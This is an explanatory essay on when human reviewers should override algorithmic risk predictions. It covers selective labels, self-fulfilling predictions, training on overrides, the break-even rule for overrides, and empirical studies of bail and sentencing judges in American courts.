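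*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the conditions for estimating a single number rather than a range. Among defendants with the same recorded facts, release must be unrelated to risk, and every kind of defendant must have some chance of release. The first condition fails whenever judges have useful private information. The second fails if judges detain everyone with a certain kind of record, because there are then no released defendants to learn from. This second failure may be part of why *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here even when judges have no information that the model lacks.

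*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes other ways to fill the gap. Researchers can use a substitute outcome available for everyone, or exploit chance differences in who decides, as *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) did with bail judges. An agency can sometimes collect the missing outcomes itself. The DWP, for example, learns something from its control cases about claims that its model would have let through. Checking a random claim takes some staff time and may cause a delay, but a court can't reasonably release a random sample of the defendants it considers dangerous.

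Selective labels also distort what judges learn from experience. A judge may hear that a high-risk defendant she released has reoffended, but she never finds out that a defendant she detained would have been harmless. Judges asked to rate the tool would remember the releases that went wrong but would not know which detentions were unnecessary.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also be self-defeating, meaning that it prompts a decision that changes the outcome and makes the prediction look false. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 40 of 100 defendants will miss court if nobody intervenes. In response, the court phones all of them the day before, and only 15 fail to turn up. The model now appears to have badly overestimated the risk. If the court retrains it on these results without recording the phone calls, the new version predicts 15%. The court then stops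 calling such defendants because their risk looks low, and 40 of the next 100 miss their hearing.

Other predictions are self-fulfilling. A lender's model might give a group of borrowers a 20% chance of default when only 10% would default at the ordinary interest rate. The lender charges them more to cover the risk, and the higher payments raise the default rate to 20%. The model now looks perfectly calibrated, and neither the lender nor the borrowers can tell from the results that the prediction was twice as high as it should have been. The lender's data would contradict a borrower who rightly complained that her score was unfair.

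To untangle such cases, an organisation has to record both what it did and what happened, and compare similar people whom it treated differently. The court could phone a random half of the defendants. This is harder when the decision also hides outcomes, as in lending, where repayments are seen only for accepted applicants. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the two problems together. In one constructed example, the model accepts only one kind of applicant, all of whom have the same outcome. Retraining on the accepted cases then provides no information about the people it turns away.

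### Training on overrides

A person who overrides a model has usually read the file and put her name to a decision, so overrides seem like better training data than ratings. But an override is still a judgment rather than an outcome, and a model trained on overrides can learn the wrong thing even when every override was correct.

Of the hundred claimants with Dana's record, 62 are fraudulent and 38 are honest, and the model recommends refusing them all. Suppose that 20 of the honest ones have a convincing letter like Dana's, and that officers pay those 20 and refuse the rest. The agency then retrains the model on its officers' decisions, counting each payment as an honest claim and each refusal as a fraudulent one. In the new training data, 80 of the 100 claimants are labeled fraudulent, so the score for Dana's record rises from 0.62 to 0.80. Those 80 include the 18 honest claimants without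 letters, because officers had no reason to depart from the recommendation in their cases.

The agency could instead train only on claims that it paid and later checked. That data would contain 20 honest claimants and no fraudulent ones, so the score for the same record would drop to nearly zero. Neither version of the model takes the letters into account. To pass on what the officers knew, the agency would have to add a field that records whether a claimant has a letter.

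Now suppose there were no letters, and officers paid the 20 claimants who were most persuasive on the phone. If fraudsters are as persuasive as anyone else, about 12 of the 20 payments would have gone to fraudsters. The log would still show 20 payments and 80 refusals, so no one could tell from it whether the officers had knowledge or were making mistakes.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether bail judges in a large American city were drawing on useful private information or adding noise. They trained a model to predict the judges' own release decisions from the facts on record. The model reproduces a judge's usual response to those facts but omits anything else that swayed her in a particular case, such as private information or a bad mood. If she does better than the model, those other influences were mostly knowledge, and if she does worse, they were mostly noise. The more skilled judges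 meaningfully outperformed the model of their decisions, while the less skilled ones did worse than theirs.

A model trained to imitate people can make better decisions than they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model trained to imitate bail judges was better at reducing crime than the judges were, presumably because it was more consistent. But a consistent model also repeats any mistake the judges share. In the same study, judges tended to be too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. The current charge is on record, so a model trained on those decisions would reproduce this pattern.

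De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed relying on expert decisions only where experts consistently agree. Their agreement can stand in for the missing outcome or help check whether a model trained on the observed outcomes is reliable. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested such a method in simulations, including some with selective labels like those at child-abuse hotlines, where the outcome is known only if staff decide to look into a call. Combining expert decisions with observed outcomes gave the best results in every simulation except the method's known failure mode. But experts who share a prejudice also agree with one another, so an agency that uses the method needs some other reason to think its experts are right.

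### Faults that ratings can reveal

Ratings are still useful. OpenAI, while explaining what went wrong with GPT-4o, maintained that a thumbs-down usually means there was a real fault. Officers and claimants can see many faults directly, without knowing who is committing fraud. An officer can report that a file mixes up two people with the same name, or that the reason given for a flag makes no sense. Dana can report that she doesn't understand why the agency refused her.

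A written comment is more useful than a bare thumbs-down because the user explains what is wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took users' complaints from real chatbot conversations and had two models revise the answers, with and without the complaint. The larger model addressed the problem in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% when not. The smaller model did so in 53% and 26%.

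An earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), reported mixed results from training on such feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the usual evaluation method is partly to blame. For cases where only the revision informed by the complaint had fixed the problem, they asked an AI judge which revision was better. It chose the one that fixed the problem in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. But their own figures also depend on an AI judge, whose verdicts on the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's.

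Before running the test, they removed complaints that reflected one user's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, and kept the ones that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which were about half. A benefits agency could similarly separate "this is wrong" from "I don't like this" in its feedback, and send the first kind to someone who can check it. If Dana reports that one of her two changes of address is a typing error, a clerk can look at her tenancy agreement the same afternoon. Correcting the error might bring her score below 0.50, and the agency would not first have to find out whether she was honest.

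## When does a person know better than the model?

A clerk who spots a typing error in an address has a fact that the fraud model lacks. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of such a fact in 1954. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, field and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person who knew about the broken leg would reject the formula's estimate.

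The example comes from Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book that mostly favoured formulas. Meehl compared experts who weighed each case in their heads with formulas that combined a few recorded facts in a fixed way. About 20 studies had made the comparison by then, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts.

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to using group statistics to reason about individuals. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. That is true, since that delinquent may differ from the others in ways that matter. But a parole board that can't tell 100 such people apart will make the fewest mistakes by predicting that all of them will reoffend. To get more than 80 right, it has to identify some of the 20 who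 won't reoffend without misjudging as many of the 80 who will.

### Formulas against experts since Meehl

For a long time, the evidence that structured judgments of crime risk are better than unstructured ones was weaker than it seemed. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews that had reached this conclusion and found that none had compared risk tools directly with unstructured judgment. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological flaws. Many treated legal or administrative decisions as people's predictions, although an official may detain someone for reasons other than risk.

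In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, members of the same group (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies that compared the two directly, with 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and any offending significantly better, and they remained more accurate after the researchers allowed for flaws in the studies.

The tools can predict better than experts and still make many mistakes for the experts to correct. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial tools in which the results ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, so even the best result left more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

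### Private information and noise

A model's prediction depends on the recorded facts, $X$. A person's depends on $X$, on private information $U$, and on noise. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a simple model to show how these interact. Suppose the outcome is

$$Y = X + U + \varepsilon_1$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is luck that nobody can foresee, and all three parts are independent and average zero. The algorithm's best prediction is $X$. In a slightly simplified version of their example, the person predicts $X + U + \varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_2$ is the noise in her judgment. The average squared errors are

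$$\text{model: } \mathrm{Var}(U) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_1) \qquad \text{person: } \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_2) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_1)$$

The person is more accurate than the model only if $\mathrm{Var}(U)$ exceeds $\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_2)$, meaning that her private information affects the outcome more than noise affects her judgment. If $U$ moves the outcome up or down by 2 points and noise moves her judgment up or down by 3, then ignoring $U$ adds 4 to the model's mean squared error and noise adds 9 to hers, so she predicts worse than the model despite having information it lacks.

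Her judgment is still useful. If the agency moved the model's estimate 30% of the way towards hers, the cost would fall to about 2.8, lower than with either estimate alone. Psychologists have long done something similar by turning a clinician's impression into a rating and entering it in a formula. An override, by contrast, adopts the person's view entirely.

The broken-leg example is unusual because the fact is certain and nearly decisive, so a person who uses it adds hardly any error to the prediction. A defendant's apparent remorse might help predict his risk, but a judge can easily misread it.

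People can also go wrong by counting the same fact twice. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 20%, and a blood test then raises it to 50%. A model that already uses the test also gives 50%. If the doctor treats the model's prediction as separate evidence, as strong as the test, she'll raise her estimate to 80% without having learned anything new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mistake mathematically. When the person and the model rely on mostly different information, seeing the prediction helps even someone who double-counts. When their information overlaps moderately, a weak model makes that person's decisions worse. When the overlap is high, either the person should decide without the prediction or the model should decide alone.

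### The break-even rule

For yes-or-no predictions, the effect of overrides comes down to simple counting. Suppose a model makes $N$ predictions and gets a share $e$ of them wrong. A reviewer overrides a share $c$ of the wrong predictions and a share $f$ of the correct ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong prediction makes it right and overriding a correct one makes it wrong. The reviewer therefore corrects $Nec$ predictions and spoils $N(1-e)f$, so the gain in correct decisions is

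$$N[ec - (1-e)f]$$

This is positive only when more than half of the overrides are right. Take a reviewer who catches half of the model's errors and wrongly overrides a tenth of its correct predictions, over 1,000 cases:

| Model's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct predictions spoiled | Net gain | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 80 | +20 | 56% |
| 10% | 50 | 90 | −40 | 36% |
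| 5% | 25 | 95 | −70 | 21% |

Setting the gain to zero gives a break-even error rate of $f/(c+f)$, which here is one in six. If the model's error rate is lower than that, the same reviewer does more harm than good, because she has fewer errors to find and more correct predictions to spoil.

Among the 100 benefit claimants with Dana's record, if officers pay the 20 with convincing letters, the rule gives a gain of 20. If they instead pay the 20 who are most persuasive on the phone, they correct about 8 errors but overturn about 12 correct predictions, a net loss of about 4.

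A better model may also change which errors are left for the reviewer to catch. Suppose a new version cuts the errors in the table's first row from 200 to 100. If the remaining 100 are the ones she was already catching, she now catches every error, and her overrides still add a net 10 correct decisions. If the new version fixed those 100 instead, she catches none, and her overrides leave the agency with 90 fewer correct decisions.

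More training on the same recorded facts can't remove errors that come from a missing fact, such as a broken leg or a letter from a refuge, and a person who has the fact may spot those errors easily. But rare errors are hard to watch for. *Flow-by-Flow (2026)* points out that inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as a model's accuracy rises. In Amin and colleagues' theory, if people never learn to use a model's predictions better, a model that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with a person.

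A person is better placed to improve on a model when the two tend to err in opposite directions. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that when human and model errors are negatively correlated, a person can combine the two predictions in a way that guarantees an improvement on average, even without knowing exactly how good each one is.

The break-even rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. At a 10% error rate, the reviewer in the table corrects 50 errors and spoils 90 correct predictions. She would still do more good than harm if correcting an error mattered more than 1.8 times as much as spoiling a correct prediction.

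### Facts and values

Alur, Laine and colleagues studied doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard tool, adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent intervention to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor came back to be admitted within 30 days.

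| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, among those with a bad outcome | Sent home, among those without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule is by far the most accurate, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome. The doctors were right only 55% of the time largely because they judged missing one patient in danger to be worse than admitting many unnecessarily. It is fairer to compare them with the rule that admits patients scoring above 1, which is almost as cautious as the doctors and somewhat more accurate.

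Angelova and colleagues separated skill from values in a similar way when they studied bail. Suppose a tool would release 70% of defendants and a judge releases 80%. More of the judge's defendants will probably miss court or be rearrested, even if she judges risk as well as the tool, because she released more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. Here, that means comparing the defendants she released with the 80% the tool scored as lowest risk. If she is only more lenient, both groups will miss court or be rearrested at the same rate. If her group's rate is higher, she is worse than the tool at identifying risky defendants. Most judges in the study were worse than the tool by this measure.

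Other value-based overrides can't be reduced to a threshold. An officer might pay a claim that is probably fraudulent because the claimant has a newborn and no food in the house. Another might refuse to act on a flag because the model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another. Neither officer has made a factual mistake, but both overrides would count as errors in a tally of correct predictions.

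Whether an official can legitimately override a prediction for reasons other than risk, such as mercy, depends on the official's role. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so mercy would not have justified an override. A sentencing judge may also weigh retribution.

An override is a poor way for an officer to act on a reason that applies to every claimant. If wrongly refusing an honest claimant is worse than the agency assumed, the agency should change the threshold for everyone. Otherwise the outcome depends on which officer opens the file. But mercy for a family with a newborn depends on that family's circumstances, so a new threshold can't replace it.

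### Testing whether experts add information

Comparing accuracy doesn't settle whether an expert has useful private information, because noise can hide it. Alur, Laine and colleagues designed a test, ExpertTest, that looks for the information directly:

1. Pair up cases that have the same recorded facts, or nearly the same.
2. Swap the expert's two decisions within randomly chosen pairs, and count the errors in the altered data.
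3. Repeat this many times. If the real decisions have fewer errors than almost all the altered versions, the expert was probably telling the cases apart by something that isn't in the records.

Suppose two patients have the same blood results, pulse and other measurements. A doctor admits one, who needs an urgent operation, and sends home the other, who recovers. Swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. If the doctor had been guessing, such swaps would remove errors about as often as they added them.

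Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the bleeding score, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs, removed them in 2, and left the number of errors unchanged in the rest. A result like this would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. So the doctors had information that the score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate. They may have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which worsen bleeding and aren't part of the score.

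The test doesn't show that doctors should override the score. Their information made a visible difference in only 44 pairs, and some of it may have been in records that a better model could use. The test also assumes that the decision to admit doesn't affect the outcome. If admission itself made an intervention more likely, the doctors' decisions would look like foresight. The hospitals reduced this problem by having a specialist decide whether to intervene.

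Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extended the idea to cases that a set of models can't tell apart. They tested eight leading chest X-ray models on 500 images for signs of a partly or fully collapsed lung. Three radiologists did about as well as the models overall. All eight models predicted a collapse in 148 of the images. In that group, the radiologists cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients who didn't have a collapse, but also 16%, 27% and 7% of those who did.

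Those percentages fit a group of 42 patients without a collapse and 106 with one. Letting each radiologist override the models would therefore have changed the number of correct diagnoses by +1, −9 and +1. The radiologists' readings contained information that the models had missed, but full overrides would have wasted almost all of it. The method in the paper instead learns from past cases how much weight to give the expert within each group. (The correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have favoured the human readers. On the other hand, the three had only the image, and a doctor who had examined the patient might have added more.)

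These tests mainly detect information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making (2025)* proposes measuring its value as the most that someone could gain by using human decisions optimally alongside the model's predictions. Real reviewers may fall far short of this upper limit.

### Sending cases to people

Showing people a prediction and letting them decide usually fails to combine the strengths of person and model. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. An alternative is to choose which cases people decide.

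Cases that are hard for the model may be just as hard for a person, so the simplest way to choose cases for human review, handing over those where the model is least confident, can work badly. Suppose an agency uses a model to assess claims. In one group of claims, the model is wrong about 38% of the time and officers about 45%. In another group, where files often mix up two people with the same name, the model is wrong about 20% of the time and officers about 5%. If the agency chose by the model's confidence, it would send officers the first group, where they do worse than the model.

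A method called learning to defer compares the model's likely error with the person's and sends the person the cases where theirs is likely to be smaller. *The Confidence Gate Theorem (2026)* traces the method to Madras and colleagues in 2018, and to Mozannar and Sontag, who in 2020 worked out how to train the predictor together with the rule for handing over cases. The method requires records of how well people decide each kind of case, which are hard to get when the decision itself prevents the outcome from being observed.

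In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used confidence to choose between a model's answer and people's answer on 1,586 questions about subjects such as science, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, against 49.9% for a majority vote of people recruited online. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between them could have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. The actual gain was 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The result is only weak evidence about officers who have information the model lacks, such as a letter, since the participants had no private information and weren't experts.

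A routing rule that uses only recorded facts can't detect the broken leg. The 90% prediction looks confident, and nothing in the professor's record shows that tonight is different. The rule could learn that professors of a certain age often break their legs, but it couldn't tell which of them had done so. *Should I stay or should I show? (2026)* points out that learning to defer bypasses the person entirely in the cases it doesn't hand over. If this were one of those cases, nobody would be there to hear from the doctor.

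A person and a model can also share a decision. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) train a second model that uses an expert's input as well as the recorded facts. They ask the expert only when the answer is likely to improve the prediction enough to justify asking. The expert's view can then count for part of the result.

The other approach leaves every decision to the person and uses an algorithm to select what she sees. Guo and Spiess propose highlighting a few facts about each case instead of giving a prediction. In a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, showing ten facts chosen separately for each home worked better than showing all 43, because some of the extra facts misled the simulated reader. An officer who saw Dana's two changes of address and new bank account, rather than a score of 0.62, could check whether the letter from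 the refuge explained them.

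## What happened when judges overrode risk scores?

A 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that crime could fall by up to 24%, with no increase in the jail population, if an algorithm rather than a judge chose whom to detain before trial. But courts generally give the prediction to a judge, who may ignore it, as Stevenson and Doleac (2019) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. The benefit therefore depends on when judges override the prediction and how often they are right to do so.

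### How a risk score reaches a bail judge

Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic American city where bail judges have received risk scores since the mid-2000s. Before each hearing, the judge gets a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for new criminal activity. The tool calculates them by adding points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and probation status. It recommends detention for everyone who scores 6 for new criminal activity, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

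The report also contains facts that the tool doesn't use. In one example, the judge could follow the tool's recommendation or side with a pretrial officer who disagreed with it. The tool recommended releasing a homeless defendant charged with endangering children, provided the defendant checked in with pretrial services in person. The officer cited a threat to a victim, a witness or the community, signs of mental illness, and the fact that the defendant was already on release for similar charges.

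Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing begins. The hearing generally takes less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail and the prosecutor almost never present. Researchers can read the same report, so they can see most of the judges' private information.

Bail is also a good test because judges in this city may consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing court or getting arrested for a new crime before the case ends, so they can't lawfully release a riskier defendant instead of a safer one out of mercy.

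The judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the tool would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained. In every 100 cases, that makes about 10 people detained and 8 or 9 released against the tool's advice, so the overrides changed who went to jail much more than how many did. (The researchers count a defendant who couldn't pay bail as detained. Some of these overrides may therefore have been accidental, because the judge expected the defendant to find the money.)

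### Comparing each judge with the tool

The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. Selective labels rule out a simple comparison, since nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues got round this with the help of the court's rota. Judges took turns covering shifts, so it was close to random which judge a defendant got, and judges on similar shifts saw similar defendants. The method has three steps:

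1. Take a group of low-scoring defendants, such as the 84.5% whom the tool recommended releasing. Some judges released nearly all of this group and others released fewer. Plot each judge's release rate within the group against the misconduct rate among those she released, and extend the trend to an imaginary judge who released them all. This estimates what would have happened if the tool had decided, which here is a misconduct rate of 13.8%.
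2. Repeat this for larger and smaller groups, to get the tool's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used.
3. Compare each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If a judge released 84.5% of defendants and 17% of them misbehaved, she did 3.2 percentage points worse than the tool.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had released the same share of defendants at random. The 70% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 97%. The 90% estimate is more precise, with an interval that starts at about 78%.

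The researchers estimate that releasing defendants at random would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7%, the average for all defendants. The rate among the people judges actually released was 15.9%. The researchers point out that releasing everyone would therefore have produced a lower rate than the judges did, but it would have led to more misconduct in total. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with nearly 15 if everyone had been released. Following the tool at the existing release rates would have led to about 300 fewer offences a year.

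Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same main finding.

One of the two assumptions behind the results is that the trend in the first step holds for defendants whom even lenient judges detained. If those defendants were far more dangerous than the trend implies, the tool would look better than it is. Without using the rota, the researchers could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool. But when they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that point, they found that at least 87% of judges did worse.

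The other assumption is that judges were pursuing the aim the law gave them. A judge who worried about violence and cared little about missed court dates would look unskilled when she only had different priorities. The researchers checked this by counting only violent offences, and then by weighting each offence by its cost to society. Neither changed the result much, and with the cost weighting, 91% of judges did worse than the tool.

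### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to rank the judges reliably, so Angelova and colleagues split them into two groups. The weaker group contained every judge with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool, and the stronger group contained the rest, possibly including a few who did worse than the tool. The average misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the tool's in the stronger group and 3.5 points above it in the weaker group.

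The stronger and weaker groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, at the same points on the risk scale, and for defendants who looked similar on the recorded facts. A court could not have identified its best judges from their override rates. Experience, gender, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict skill either. Only a background in law enforcement did, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

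The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose report contained an officer's warning, even though those facts did predict misconduct. When the researchers surveyed 28 of the judges about how they set monetary bail, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

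Stronger judges were also about 10 percentage points less likely to require monetary bail from defendants with the same risk score, and more likely to require supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim. A judge who sets bail has to guess what the defendant can afford, which the report doesn't include. Part of the stronger judges' advantage may also have come from the conditions they set. If treatment keeps a defendant out of trouble, the judge who ordered it will seem to have released a safer defendant.

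Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case they were deciding. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone accused of committing a killing, rape or similar crime while on pretrial release, usually after a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate didn't change significantly. Across all judges, the extra detentions didn't detectably reduce the misconduct rate, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

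A court might want to let only its better judges override the tool. Skill did persist. Judges who appeared 1 percentage point worse than the tool in the first half of their cases were, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half. But each judge had decided about 600 cases, which was too few to be sure of most individual judges' skill.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the tool's recommendations, so the study can't show whether they would have decided better or worse without them. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment's results in a randomly chosen half of first hearings and withheld them in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk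 scores affect judges' decisions.

The judge had to choose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything, and cash bail. The county's formula turned the PSA scores into a recommendation for one or the other. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. They knew what the tool recommended in every case, including those where the judge didn't:

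| | Recommendation withheld (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges can't override a recommendation they haven't seen, so only the right-hand column contains overrides in the strict sense. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points, so most of the disagreement would have existed even if judges hadn't seen it.

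Random assignment let the researchers test whether the recommendation reduced errors despite the selective labels problem, which is that nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have behaved well on a signature bond. Suppose that, in every 100 cases, the judge gives signature bonds to 60 people who then behave well when she can't see the recommendation, and to 57 when she can. Because cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well, $H$. The judge imposes unnecessary bail on $H - 60$ of them when she can't see the recommendation and $H - 57$ when she can, which is 3 more, whatever $H$ is.

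In the real data, showing the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the tool automatically. They could calculate only a range, because the tool would have released some people whom the judge didn't. But the tool would clearly have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than the judge did. Its total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's when the researchers counted errors about new violent crime.

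Whether to prefer the judge to the tool depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear. For violent crime, it favours the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. Below those values the data don't show which is better, and they didn't clearly favour the tool at any value the researchers tried. Llama 3, an older open language model, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.

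The final results, in Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, agree with these interim ones. The assessment influenced judges' decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the assessment and 58% when the judge didn't. Most of the others got bail of $500 or less. But across the whole trial, 28% of defendants went on to new criminal activity when the judge saw the assessment and 27% when the judge didn't, not a significant difference. The assessment also didn't change failures to appear or days spent in jail.

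Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA didn't separate risky from safe defendants well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores for failure to appear missed court at similar rates. The second is that bail hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one kind of bond but not under another. If so, even a perfect prediction could have prevented little misconduct. Some of the bail decisions that the interim analysis counted as correct would also have achieved nothing, because the judge required money from defendants who missed court anyway.

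### Mercy for young defendants in Virginia

Sentencing judges have aims besides preventing crime, which makes their overrides harder to assess. In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who would normally go to jail or prison. The state wanted to keep the least risky quarter of them out. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, the judge saw a ticked box recommending alternative punishment, such as probation. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges followed that recommendation less than half the time.

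Risk scores still influenced judges. Defendants who scored just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But a comparison of eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change found no overall reduction in incarceration and no robust evidence of less reoffending. Judges had given shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

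Judges consistently treated some groups more leniently than their risk scores implied. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) compares defendants who had the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. Defendants under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants, women got sentences about 12% shorter than men, and married people were treated somewhat more leniently than unmarried people.

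Judges' leniency towards young defendants matters most, because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending and counts heavily in the score. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they see young people as less to blame for what they do, even if they are likely to reoffend. If judges had always followed the tool, its introduction would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual rise was 4 points.

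Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the risk scores, incarceration would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences. Whether the judges' overrides were a mistake therefore depends on how much weight a court should give to youth, which can't be determined from the score.

According to the 2019 working paper, judges appeared to use the scores less over the years, which may mean that they didn't find them useful. The tool was not very accurate. When comparing a person who reoffended with one who didn't, it gave the higher score to the reoffender about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A more complex model that used many more facts reached only 59%, so better software alone could not have fixed this.

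A separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, yet sentences for rape fell overall. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have. The researchers suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame, though they couldn't test this. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found a similar effect in a natural experiment where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases, and Albright thinks this may be because it changed the consequences judges face for certain decisions.

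### Racial effects

Overrides can narrow or widen racial gaps. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. About a third of judges released the two groups at more similar rates than the tool would have. These tended to be the more accurate judges, which suggests that a court there could make fairer decisions without losing accuracy.

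Judges' reaction to unrelated violent crimes had the opposite effect. After such a case, non-white defendants' chance of release fell by 10 percentage points, while white defendants' chance barely changed. If a judge had overridden a risk score in that state of mind, the decision would have been inaccurate and discriminatory, and the individual file would not have revealed it.

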